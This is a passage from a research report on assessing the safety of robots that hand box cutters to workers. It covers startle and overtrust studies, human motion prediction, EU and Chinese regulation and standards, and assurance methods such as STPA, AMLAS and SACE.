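*Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) points out that a startled person can make rapid involuntary movements even when the robot could not hurt them by contact. An experiment with 29 participants measured how often this happens at different robot speeds and distances. The researchers then built a speed limiter that keeps the expected frequency below a chosen level. In a validation experiment, it prevented involuntary movements in five out of six cases. Six cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but the method gives an assessor something more measurable than a vague instruction not to frighten people.

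### Differences in size, age and ability

A handover position that suits one worker can be wrong for another. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes handovers to 10 workers at five distances. At the farthest, all 10 had to lean forward to reach the object. When the robot moved to the nearest, five flinched. All but one, a participant in a wheelchair, then approached it again to continue.

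A robot that stays far away to avoid startling people may therefore make them lean towards the blade. An assessor has to test both effects with the people who will use the bench, including seated workers and those with a short reach. The pain studies behind the contact limits tested healthy adults, so the limits may not protect a child or a frail care-home resident.

### Three ways to represent the worker

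An assessor can assume the worst about how people move, learn their movements from recordings, or observe them in trials.

| Method | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Protection against any movement within the assumed speed | Faster movements, and what the person is trying to do |
| Models learned from recordings | A smaller region to avoid, so the robot can work closer | Rare reactions and people unlike those recorded |
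| Trials with participants | Reactions that nobody thought to model | Rare events, long-term habits and dangerous mistakes |

Worst-case bounds are the basis of the reachable sets used in proofs. They require no theory of why the worker moves, but a bound on the speed of her hand does not show whether she will reach for the handle or the blade. Such bounds also protect only people the robot has detected. The camera-based system of Thumm and colleagues, which can use either a speed bound or a learned prediction, assumes that exactly one person is present. A colleague who leans in to borrow a screwdriver would violate that assumption.

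Learned models do well on ordinary movements and badly on sudden ones. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a network to predict a person's next second of movement from the recent movements of both person and robot. One of their tests used HARPER, a set of recordings of 17 people with a four-legged Spot robot. The table shows how far the predicted joint positions were from the real ones on average:

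| Action | Error after 0.4 s | Error after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 29 mm | 100 mm |
| Walk, then avoid the robot to the right | 20 mm | 76 mm |
| Walk, then collide sideways | 48 mm | 183 mm |
| Walk, then collide backwards | 59 mm | 209 mm |

If an engineer added a safety margin of 10 centimetres because that was the average error after one second, the average error in the backward collisions would be twice the margin. The error for a hand can also be much larger than the average over all joints.

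Giving the network data on the robot's movements reduced its error only slightly. After one second, the average error was 100 millimetres for the full version and 104 for a simpler version without that data. Several rival models did worse when given the robot's movements.

*PrediFlow* (2025), a prediction method for taking products apart with a robot, relied on a single custom dataset because large recordings of close interaction in manufacturing are lacking. More factory data might improve predictions, but even a large dataset would contain few accidents, so the model would have few examples of the situations where a correct prediction matters most.

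Trials with participants make it unnecessary to predict reactions, but their design limits what they can show. For example, every volunteer in the BERT 2 user trials was ready to take the object. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), participants watched an industrial arm instead of working with it, partly to keep the study simple. Such a study can show how people respond to a nearby arm, but it can't show when they would reach for a tool.

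Trials can also supply data for a model. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, recorded nearly 70 people whom a robot guided after a smoke alarm went off. They measured each person's speed, distance from the robot and response time, and planned to use the results to simulate evacuees. They described the range of behaviour instead of testing whether group averages differed. This suits safety work, because a worker who reaches in unusually early matters more than the average one.

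Nayyar and Wagner warn that behaviour in one emergency may not predict behaviour in another, and that researchers must occasionally repeat the physical trials to check whether a model still matches reality. For the box-cutter robot, an assessor could record when workers reach, look and let go, in their first week and again after several months. Simulations could then use the measured range, while a worst-case bound limits the harm from movements outside it.

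### When people trust a robot too much

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots took place in a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room, but did so badly for half of them. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, entered the wrong room or drove in circles. While the participant read an article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had used to enter.

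All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. The calculation used for handovers without a failure gives 95% confidence that at least 89% of similar people would follow it in the same situation. In a further test, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two went in and two stayed with the robot, according to the news site Daily Dot.

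The result does not show that people trust robots in general. Most of the volunteers were students, and they knew they were taking part in a study, so some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Later work found that trust depends heavily on the situation. Wagner reports a virtual experiment in which remote participants chose whether to follow a robot during an emergency. Either one robot led them to the exit, or several robots along the route pointed the way:

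| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% followed | 45% |
| One robot leads, after a mistake | 60% | under 12% |
| Several robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Several robots point, after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with a drone that offered advice. They followed the advice so rarely that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis. An earlier mistake reduced trust, and other people's behaviour mattered even more. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may rely more on a faulty robot when they feel in real danger, which would explain why virtual experiments find less trust.

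People can also trust a robot too much when there is no physical threat. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to identify targets in a simulated drone mission as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who changed their minds had been less confident in their initial judgement.

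This suggests that during a handover, a worker who cannot see whether the blade is retracted may take the robot's steady approach as a sign that it is. But none of these experiments involved handing over a tool, so an assessor cannot assume their percentages apply. A more direct test would have the robot make a harmless mistake, such as bringing the wrong tool, and then offer a blunt dummy cutter with its blade out. The assessor would count how many workers reach for it without looking.

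Observing people is better than asking them what they did because, as Wagner notes, their recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, often questioned a robot's ethical advice. None mentioned following it blindly, but some may have done so.

### Measuring whether people feel safe

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, whatever the actual risk. The simplest way to measure it is a questionnaire. *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of four-legged robots, averaged participants' five-point ratings of eight aspects of the encounter. Such an average can hide one frightening moment. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) therefore also had participants rate separate parts of a robot's approach. Its overall scale ran from "unsafe" to "overly safe", so the highest score was not necessarily the best.

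Physiological sensors record continuously, whereas people have to answer questionnaires after the event or interrupt the task to do so. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) used heart signals and the skin's electrical activity, which changes with sweating, to look for acute stress. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robotic limbs worn on the body, compared skin conductance in the five seconds before a limb approached with the peak one to five seconds afterwards. These signals show that a person was aroused, but joy or effort can cause arousal as well as fear.

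Researchers can also measure how close people choose to come. *Safe Spot* recorded the positions of the person and the robot ten times a second, using trackers on the person's lower back and the robot's body. Tracking the back works for someone walking past a robot. In a handover, the worker's back may stay still while her hand moves towards the blade, so the assessor would have to track the hand. A short distance is also ambiguous, because she may come close because she is confident or because she cannot otherwise reach the tool.

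### Feeling safe and being safe

People can feel comfortable while the danger increases. In the 2023 study of newcomers, the robot's speed did not significantly affect comfort, but the amount of shared workspace did. Yet in the standard contact model, doubling the speed doubles the peak force. The robot in the study was fairly slow, so people might notice a larger change in speed. Even so, an assessor cannot use comfort to choose a speed limit.

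A padded arm that meets every force limit can still cause an injury if it frightens a worker into jerking her hand against an open blade. An assessor cannot rely on visible fear as a warning. In the sheltered workshops, half of the participants flinched when the robot came close, although none showed signs of fear or discomfort towards it.

An assessment should cover perceived safety because it may affect how workers behave. The assessor should ask what workers do when they are frightened and what they stop checking when they are relaxed. A high comfort score is welcome, but it cannot compensate for a contact force above the limit.

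### Do safety engineers and trust researchers work apart?

In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi argues that two research communities have developed separately. Formal verification researchers prove properties that few users can understand, while trust researchers study people's confidence without connecting it to those proofs. The position paper proposes verifying trust and safety together. It would call an action trustworthy if the robot can explain it to the particular user and the action is predictable in the task and safe within stated constraints.

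Part of the evidence for this divide is weak. The paper cites surveys in which only 44% of people felt comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted they were ready to use it safely. Those figures are about AI in business, so they do not show that people reject robots whose safety has been verified.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety. Fewer addressed cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions, where the review places trust and perceived safety. Sárosi calls for more work that spans these areas.

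The review supports the claim that research is lopsided, at least for humanoids, but it doesn't show that the field is divided. Showing that would require counting how many studies measure both physical risk and people's responses. Some researchers combine the two. For example, the speed limiter designed to avoid startling people works together with an existing one based on injury data. The divide is therefore a real tendency, but Salehi Fathabadi overstates it.

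The proposed definition of trustworthiness also leaves out how much a worker relies on the robot. Even if the robot explains its actions, behaves predictably and stays within its constraints, the worker might trust it with a task that nobody has verified it for. An assessor needs to compare the worker's trust with what the robot can do, and treat too much trust as a hazard.

### What researchers may not test on people

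No ethical trial can find out how badly a robot injures someone by letting it happen. Researchers have to assemble the evidence from substitutes:

- **Pain thresholds** come from living volunteers, but stop well short of injury.
- **Cadavers** can show when bone breaks or skin tears. They cannot show pain, tensed muscles or a hand that pulls back.
- **Dummies** can take dangerous blows, but they have no reactions of their own.
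- **Computer models** can vary body size and the angle of impact, but they need data from the other three to be credible.

Even trials without harmful contact can raise ethical problems. Wagner explains that people may panic in a staged emergency, but the data are doubtful if nobody believes the emergency is real. Similarly, in a handover trial, workers who know that the cutter is blunt may handle it carelessly, but letting them believe it is sharp deceives them and may frighten them. Workers may also feel unable to refuse if their employer runs the trial, so an independent ethics committee should review it and participants should be free to stop without giving a reason.

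Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring separately how often unwanted contact occurs and how often it would cut someone. For the first, they could coat a blunt blade with washable ink and count the marks it leaves on workers' gloves. For the second, they could run tests on synthetic skin. Multiplying the two results gives an estimated injury rate without anyone being hurt.

The estimate would still omit how a person reacts to feeling a real edge, because ink cannot provoke that reaction and synthetic skin has no reflexes. A worker who snatches her hand away, for example, may drag it along the blade and turn a scratch into a deep cut.

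## What do laws and standards require of learning-based robots?

Before selling a robot in the European Union, a manufacturer has to declare that it meets the legal safety requirements, even if the evidence about injuries is incomplete. The Machinery Directive of 2006 sets the rules for this declaration until 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces it the next day. The European Union wrote the regulation partly because the directive did not fully cover AI and robots that learn.

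A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the rules for manufacturers apply to an employer that assembles a robot and trains its policy in-house.

### Requirements for the machine

Annex III of the regulation lists essential health and safety requirements. They state what a manufacturer must achieve and leave most of the methods to standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use other methods if their technical file shows that these work.

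Several requirements fit a handover closely:

- No object that the machine holds may fall or fly out.
- The design must allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. This includes the worker in a wheelchair.
- Protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress must suit people who share the machine's space or interact with it.
- A power failure must not create a hazardous situation. This is hard to achieve for a humanoid that falls over without power.

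The European Union adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it will do and why.

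An engineer can enforce a movement space with a geometric limit, but a task is harder to define for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any sentence as an instruction. If the manufacturer defines the task as "bring a closed cutter to a trained worker who asked for it", fetching scissors breaks the rule, but if the definition is "bring tools", almost nothing the robot fetches would break it.

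### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For the categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. A category belongs in Part A if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets a further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk.

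Two entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that manufacturers sell separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Both apply only to systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", use "machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function. The requirement of a safety function excludes much of what makes a learning-based robot hard to assess:

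| Learned component of the box-cutter robot | Does it ensure a safety function? |
|---|---|
| A network recognises people and triggers the protective stop | Yes |
| A network blocks the handover unless it sees that the blade is retracted | Yes |
| The VLA signals that a handover is under way, and the safety controller relaxes the minimum separation | Probably, because a false signal would remove a protection |
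| The VLA chooses the arm's motion, and a separate conventional layer limits speed and force | Probably not |

The VLA in the last row determines whether the robot offers the worker the handle or the blade, yet the manufacturer could probably assess it without outside help.

If an entry applies, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In type examination, the notified body examines a representative design and issues a certificate for up to five years. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, the body checks an individual machine.

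*Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limit the assessment of a system built into a machine to that system alone. A notified body could therefore approve the network that detects people without observing the robot hand an object to a person.

It would also have to decide what evidence to accept. DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of the German accident insurers, argues that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe, because tiny changes in conditions can make these systems seem unpredictable.

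### Does a frozen policy count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that is frozen after training. Developers usually freeze networks in this way, so that the weights stay fixed while the robot works. The term could be read narrowly to cover only systems that continue to learn in use, or broadly to include frozen networks as well, because their behaviour developed from data.

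Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports the broad reading. It argues that the risks come from how learned systems behave, regardless of when the learning took place. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the regulation's preamble gives the argument some support. The preamble lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network can have all four.

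The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the term would be redundant alongside "machine learning approaches". *Control systems in the new regulation*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they place it on the market, which suggests that the behaviour changes after that point.

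The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network arguably meets the first condition but fits the second poorly, because nobody programmed its behaviour.

The narrow reading is more natural, but it leads to odd results. A simple system that adjusts one safety threshold during use would need outside assessment, while a frozen billion-parameter network that detects people would not.

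The European Commission is preparing a guide that could settle the question in practice, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that, by 11 November 2026, the Commission had published only four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editorial group had not fully agreed on its draft about AI safety functions. Until the Commission takes a position, a manufacturer who uses a frozen network in a safety function would be prudent to involve a notified body. Otherwise, an authority that prefers the broad reading could object that the manufacturer used the wrong procedure.

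The rules on task limits and on communicating planned actions also refer to self-evolving behaviour, but they are not limited to systems that ensure a safety function. On the broad reading, they could therefore apply to the VLA that moves the arm, even if no notified body has to examine it.

### Updates after the sale

The manufacturer has to cover any updates it foresees, such as planned retraining of a frozen policy, in its original risk assessment. An unplanned change can be a "substantial modification", in which case whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to carry out a new conformity assessment.

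The definition covers only changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

An employer might retrain the VLA on its own recordings and find that the robot starts to offer some cutters blade first. If the employer solves the problem by connecting a blade sensor to the safety controller, the change probably qualifies as a substantial modification. If the employer relies on more training instead, the change may not qualify, even though the blade posed the same hazard to the worker.

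The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, and this log must remain available for five years. This would help investigators find out which version was running when an accident happened. But if the VLA does not count as safety software, the log may not show when the policy changed.

### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

The EU originally placed AI in machinery under two laws. One was the AI Act of 2024, its general law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Annex I of the act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Most of the act does not apply to products covered by Section B, so lawmakers have to build the requirements into those product laws.

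The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are amendments that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act, including its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

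In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. However, these standards are late, which is one reason the EU gives for postponing the AI Act's own duties for high-risk AI in products to the same date in 2028.

It is also unclear whether the new requirements will apply to frozen networks. The delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI, and under the AI Act of 2024, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment. If a frozen network falls outside Part A of the Machinery Regulation, the new requirements will probably not apply to it.

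### One law or a gap in protection?

The main argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to assess the same system twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine. A single law could also adapt the AI requirements to machinery, for example by specifying what training data a network needs before it may be used to stop an arm near a person.

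The European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers will face uncertainty until August 2028 (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Its paper, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The point about duplicate work is well founded, since the preamble of Regulation 2026/1744 itself describes provisions that let companies combine the AI Act's procedures with existing ones.

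The complaint about timing is weaker. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would not have applied to it until August 2028, because the same regulation postponed them for all Section A products. The Machinery Regulation's requirements apply from January 2027, so binding rules will cover the 18 months in between.

The greater danger is that the Commission misses its deadline or weakens the requirements. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have taken effect automatically in August 2028. Under Section B, they depend on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to adopt and that Parliament or the Council could still block. EUROGIP says the result will depend on what these acts contain.

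Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, and there is no record that could explain why. The Machinery Regulation may require such a record, depending on whether the brake counts as self-evolving. But the recorded data are only for proving conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and the rule does not give an injured worker or a safety representative the right to see the data.

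### Which standard fits which robot?

Robot standards differ mainly by where the robot works and whether it can stay upright without power. A new ISO standard goes through a working draft, a committee draft, a public enquiry and a final draft before publication.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots in places closed to the public | Published in 2025 |
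| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal or commercial use | 2014 edition; revision awaiting final approval in September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Committee draft in June 2026; unpublished in September |
| ISO 25874 | Industrial and service robots outside ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 | Working draft in June 2026 |

The September entries come from Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a buyer's guide to humanoids. It stresses that the applicable standard depends on how the robot is actually used. A robot arm that hands over cutters in a factory falls under ISO 10218, but if the same arm served coffee in a care home, ISO 13482 would be the natural choice.

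The draft revision of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2024) covers close interaction in separate clauses on physical contact during human-robot interaction, mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. The clauses on decisions and awareness each include a part on verification and validation. The draft excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218, so a factory could not rely on it for the box-cutter robot's arm, though it could borrow ideas from it.

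A humanoid that handed over cutters in the same factory would need ISO 25785-1, which is not yet finished. This first part covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into applications. A handover is an application, so much of it would fall under the second part, which does not yet exist.

ISO 25874 would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. ISO's stated scope for the working draft excludes robots covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482, so the standard would mainly help with new kinds of robot that neither covers.

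### China's standards for humanoids

China has published six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) interviews E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion control standard. Five of the standards set technical requirements for the general framework, perception, planning, motion control and manipulation. The sixth specifies a simulation platform for testing different companies' robots in the same scenes and under the same rules, so that their results are comparable.

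Unlike the EU's general requirements, the Chinese standards contain many specific numbers:

| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s recommended |
| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information for planning | At least 95% accuracy |
| Updating the robot's measurements of its own body | At least 200 times a second |

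Beijing Daily calls the speed limit a "red line" for safety, but also a recommendation. It would not always prevent a painful collision. Suppose a humanoid with an effective mass of 60 kilograms walks into a worker's chest at 0.5 metres per second. With the values used earlier for the chest, the contact formula gives a force of

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k} = 0.5\sqrt{24 \times 25{,}000} \approx 387 \text{ N}$$

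which is well above ISO's limit of 280 newtons. A walking speed also says nothing about how fast the arms may move.

Most of the other thresholds measure competence. At 90% success, a robot that fetched 40 cutters per shift could fail to grasp four of them. A manufacturer could show this success rate with 95% confidence with 29 successful grasps in a row, which is far too few to reveal a rare injury. E Lei describes the figures as minimums, and they are useful for rejecting robots that cannot do the work. The common simulation platform is the more interesting innovation, though it will have the usual difficulty simulating contact and human reactions.

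In August, China's industry ministry set out a plan to finish a hundred or more important humanoid standards by 2028, as Xinhua reports in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft plan covers testing methods, application scenarios, safety governance and ethics, and was open for public comment until 23 September.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the conformity assessment that the EU requires before an industrial robot goes on sale. Federal law requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and industry standards describe how to do so. *Q&A* (Mattalian, 2026) covers the most relevant standards: ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 (the American counterpart of ISO 10218) and R15.08 (for industrial mobile robots).

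Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, the head of Agility Robotics, wants policymakers to keep favouring voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules. Her company sells humanoid robots, so it would have to comply with any such rules.

### Which rules apply to the box-cutter robot?

In the EU, the whole box-cutter robot has to meet the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer can use ISO 10218 for the arm and the handover, but not for the drive across the hall. For the drive, it could use ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The TS 22440 series, on AI within safety functions, is still in draft.

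These rules cover most of the robot's hazards in general terms. They are much less specific about how to test a learned policy:

| What the manufacturer has to show | Main rule | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| The arm does not hit or clamp the worker too hard | ISO 10218-2 | Where to measure when the path changes every time |
| The network detects everyone near the arm | Machinery Regulation, perhaps with a notified body | Which people and situations to test, and how many errors are acceptable |
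| The robot stays within its defined task | Machinery Regulation, if the VLA counts as self-evolving | How many objects and wordings to try |
| The cutter does not fall | Machinery Regulation | How many handovers are enough |
| The blade does not cut anyone | Machinery Regulation, through the risk assessment | How to test for cuts, and what limit to use |
| The worker understands what the robot will do next | Machinery Regulation, if the VLA counts as self-evolving | How to measure understanding |
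| A planned update is safe | Machinery Regulation, through the risk assessment | How many tests to repeat |

Specific rules may not cover a hazard such as the blade. The regulation restricts sharp edges on accessible parts of a machine, but a cutter in the gripper is arguably a load rather than a part. The manufacturer must still consider it in the risk assessment, without a numerical limit to aim for.

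Manufacturers have to fill these gaps themselves and justify their choices in the technical file. One manufacturer might test 50 handovers with its own engineers, while another tests 30,000 with a dummy hand and several hundred with workers of different heights and abilities. Both could sign the same declaration of conformity, and an employer would see the same CE mark on both robots.

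## What would an adequate assessment framework have to cover?

No rule fixes how much evidence a manufacturer needs for a learned policy. Assessment frameworks are intended to fill this gap by setting out which analyses a developer should do, in what order, and how to combine the results into a safety case. But only one of the applications described below involves a robot that is meant to touch people.

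### Finding the hazards

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces the method to a handbook with four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a cut hand, and the hazards that could lead to them.
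2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why an unsafe command might occur.

The developer then derives safety requirements from the results. For the third step, it helps to have a list of ways to go wrong. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, adapted five guide words for robots from a related method called SHARD. Applied to the command "open the gripper", they produce the following hazards:

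| Guide word | Hazard in the box-cutter handover |
|---|---|
| Omission | The gripper stays shut, and the worker tugs harder |
| Commission | The gripper opens while the robot drives past someone |
| Early | The gripper opens before she has a firm hold, and the cutter falls |
| Late | The gripper opens when she is already pulling hard, and her hand jerks back |
| Value | The gripper opens only halfway, and the cutter twists as she pulls |

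Every part of the robot could be working in each of these cases. Stefanakos and colleagues likewise found that many hazards in MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, without any component failing. MammoBot is the closest application to a handover because its arms hold the patient's body.

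STPA produces a traceable list of unsafe commands and the requirements that prevent them, but it does not estimate how often a command goes wrong or how hard a gripper may press. STPA's steps fit engineered components well, but *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural networks. The fourth step is the hardest for a VLA, because analysts cannot trace an early release to a line of code. SHARD also examines a design, so its findings are less useful if the finished robot differs from that design, as a retrained one may.

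An older method, failure mode and effects analysis, has a different weakness. Engineers score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, points out that a catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 1 and 1 gets the same total as a minor one with scores of 1, 1 and 10. A rare accident that severs a tendon could therefore rank the same as a hard-to-detect scratch on the cutter's handle.

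### Evidence for a learned component

Hazard analysis can establish that the robot must not approach with an exposed blade, but not whether a neural network can recognise one. A method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers this part. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version. It has six stages, shown here for a network that checks whether the blade is retracted:

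| Stage | Evidence for the blade check |
|---|---|
| Scope | A statement of what the network must detect, where, and how reliably |
| Requirements | A test score that the trained network must reach, and the range of lighting, dirt and angles in which it must do so |
| Data | Proof that the images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced |
| Training | A log of design choices, and test results on images kept out of training |
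| Verification | Results on deliberately difficult images, collected independently of the developers |
| Deployment | Repeated tests on the robot's own computer, and a plan for monitoring |

The tests on the robot's own computer matter because developers often compress a network to fit it, which can make the network less accurate.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the first stage with a self-driving car. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres, since the car gets many chances to see each sign. The same reasoning is risky for a blade. If the check misses an exposed blade in 5% of images and the robot takes five images, the chance of missing it every time is

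$$0.05^5 \approx \frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

but only if the errors are independent. If the gripper's finger hides the blade in one image, it probably hides it in all five, and the chance stays near 5%.

Developers have used the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* in healthcare, cars and aerospace. It links to three example cases, but none involves a robot within reach of a person. The cases cover satellites that detect wildfires, emergency braking for pedestrians and advice on treating sepsis.

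AMLAS also focuses on supervised learning for perception and prediction. The blade check fits, but a vision-language-action model that moves the arm does not, and Paterson and colleagues leave autonomous decision-making to future work. AMLAS adds no limits for contact. It takes the network's safety requirements from an analysis of the whole system, so if nobody considered a sliding edge in that analysis, the network's safety case will not cover it.

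### The whole robot in its surroundings

York's companion method, set out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the complete system in eight stages. The developer defines the operating conditions, identifies hazardous scenarios, specifies how the robot must behave to stay safe, and breaks that specification down into requirements for each part. The developer then justifies the design, handles failures that the design introduces, plans for situations outside the operating conditions, and verifies the result.

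The second stage is especially useful for a robot that acts on what it perceives. The developer compares the real situation with what the robot takes it to be, then considers each possible decision:

| Blade | Robot's estimate | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Put the cutter down out of reach | Safe |
| Exposed | Exposed | Approach | Possible cut |
| Exposed | Retracted | Approach | Possible cut, with no alarm |
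| Retracted | Exposed | Stop halfway | No cut, but the worker may lean in to take it |
| Retracted | Retracted | Approach | Normal handover |

A better network would help in the third and fourth cases, but not in the second, where the robot recognises the danger and approaches anyway.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn against defining operating conditions too coarsely. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, the conditions have to distinguish adults from children. For an office robot, they have to distinguish translucent walls from other walls, because laser sensors may miss the translucent ones. Here, "worker" and "cutter" would similarly need separate entries for seated workers, gloved hands and cutters whose blade sticks.

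Their examples include robots that move among office staff, but people appear only as obstacles. The robot can continue, slow down, change path or stop, and none of these options specifies how it should move through the last ten centimetres to a waiting hand. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) has the same limitation. It proposes linking the ordinary risk assessment to a structured safety argument, with evidence that usually comes from simulators, but its example aims to prevent all contact with a moving robot.

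SACE also stops at deployment, and it assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers more of the product's life. Like SACE, it centres on a safety case. It lists the topics the case must address but leaves most methods and pass criteria to the developer. It was written mainly for self-driving vehicles, for which touching a person is always a failure, so it does not specify how much force a robot may apply to, for example, a person's hand.

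Newer proposals cover embodied AI from research to scrapping. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the duties of embodied AI developers with those of developers of purely digital AI. Some duties carry over unchanged, others need to be adapted, and a few, such as physical safety, are new. But physical safety is only one of 24 categories, alongside data privacy and energy efficiency, so a developer would still have to work out what it means for a gripper that closes on a finger.

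### A safety case for the box-cutter handover

The main claim could be that the robot hands closed cutters to trained workers in one hall at acceptable risk, with "acceptable" defined by a number. Suppose the employer and the workers' representatives agree on fewer than one cut per million handovers. With 12 benches, 40 handovers per bench each day and 250 working days a year, that limit is equivalent to one cut in about eight years.

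The claim holds only under stated operating conditions:

- The robot carries one model of self-retracting cutter.
- The recipient is a trained adult, standing or seated, and nobody else is within reach of the arm.
- The lighting is within the tested range.
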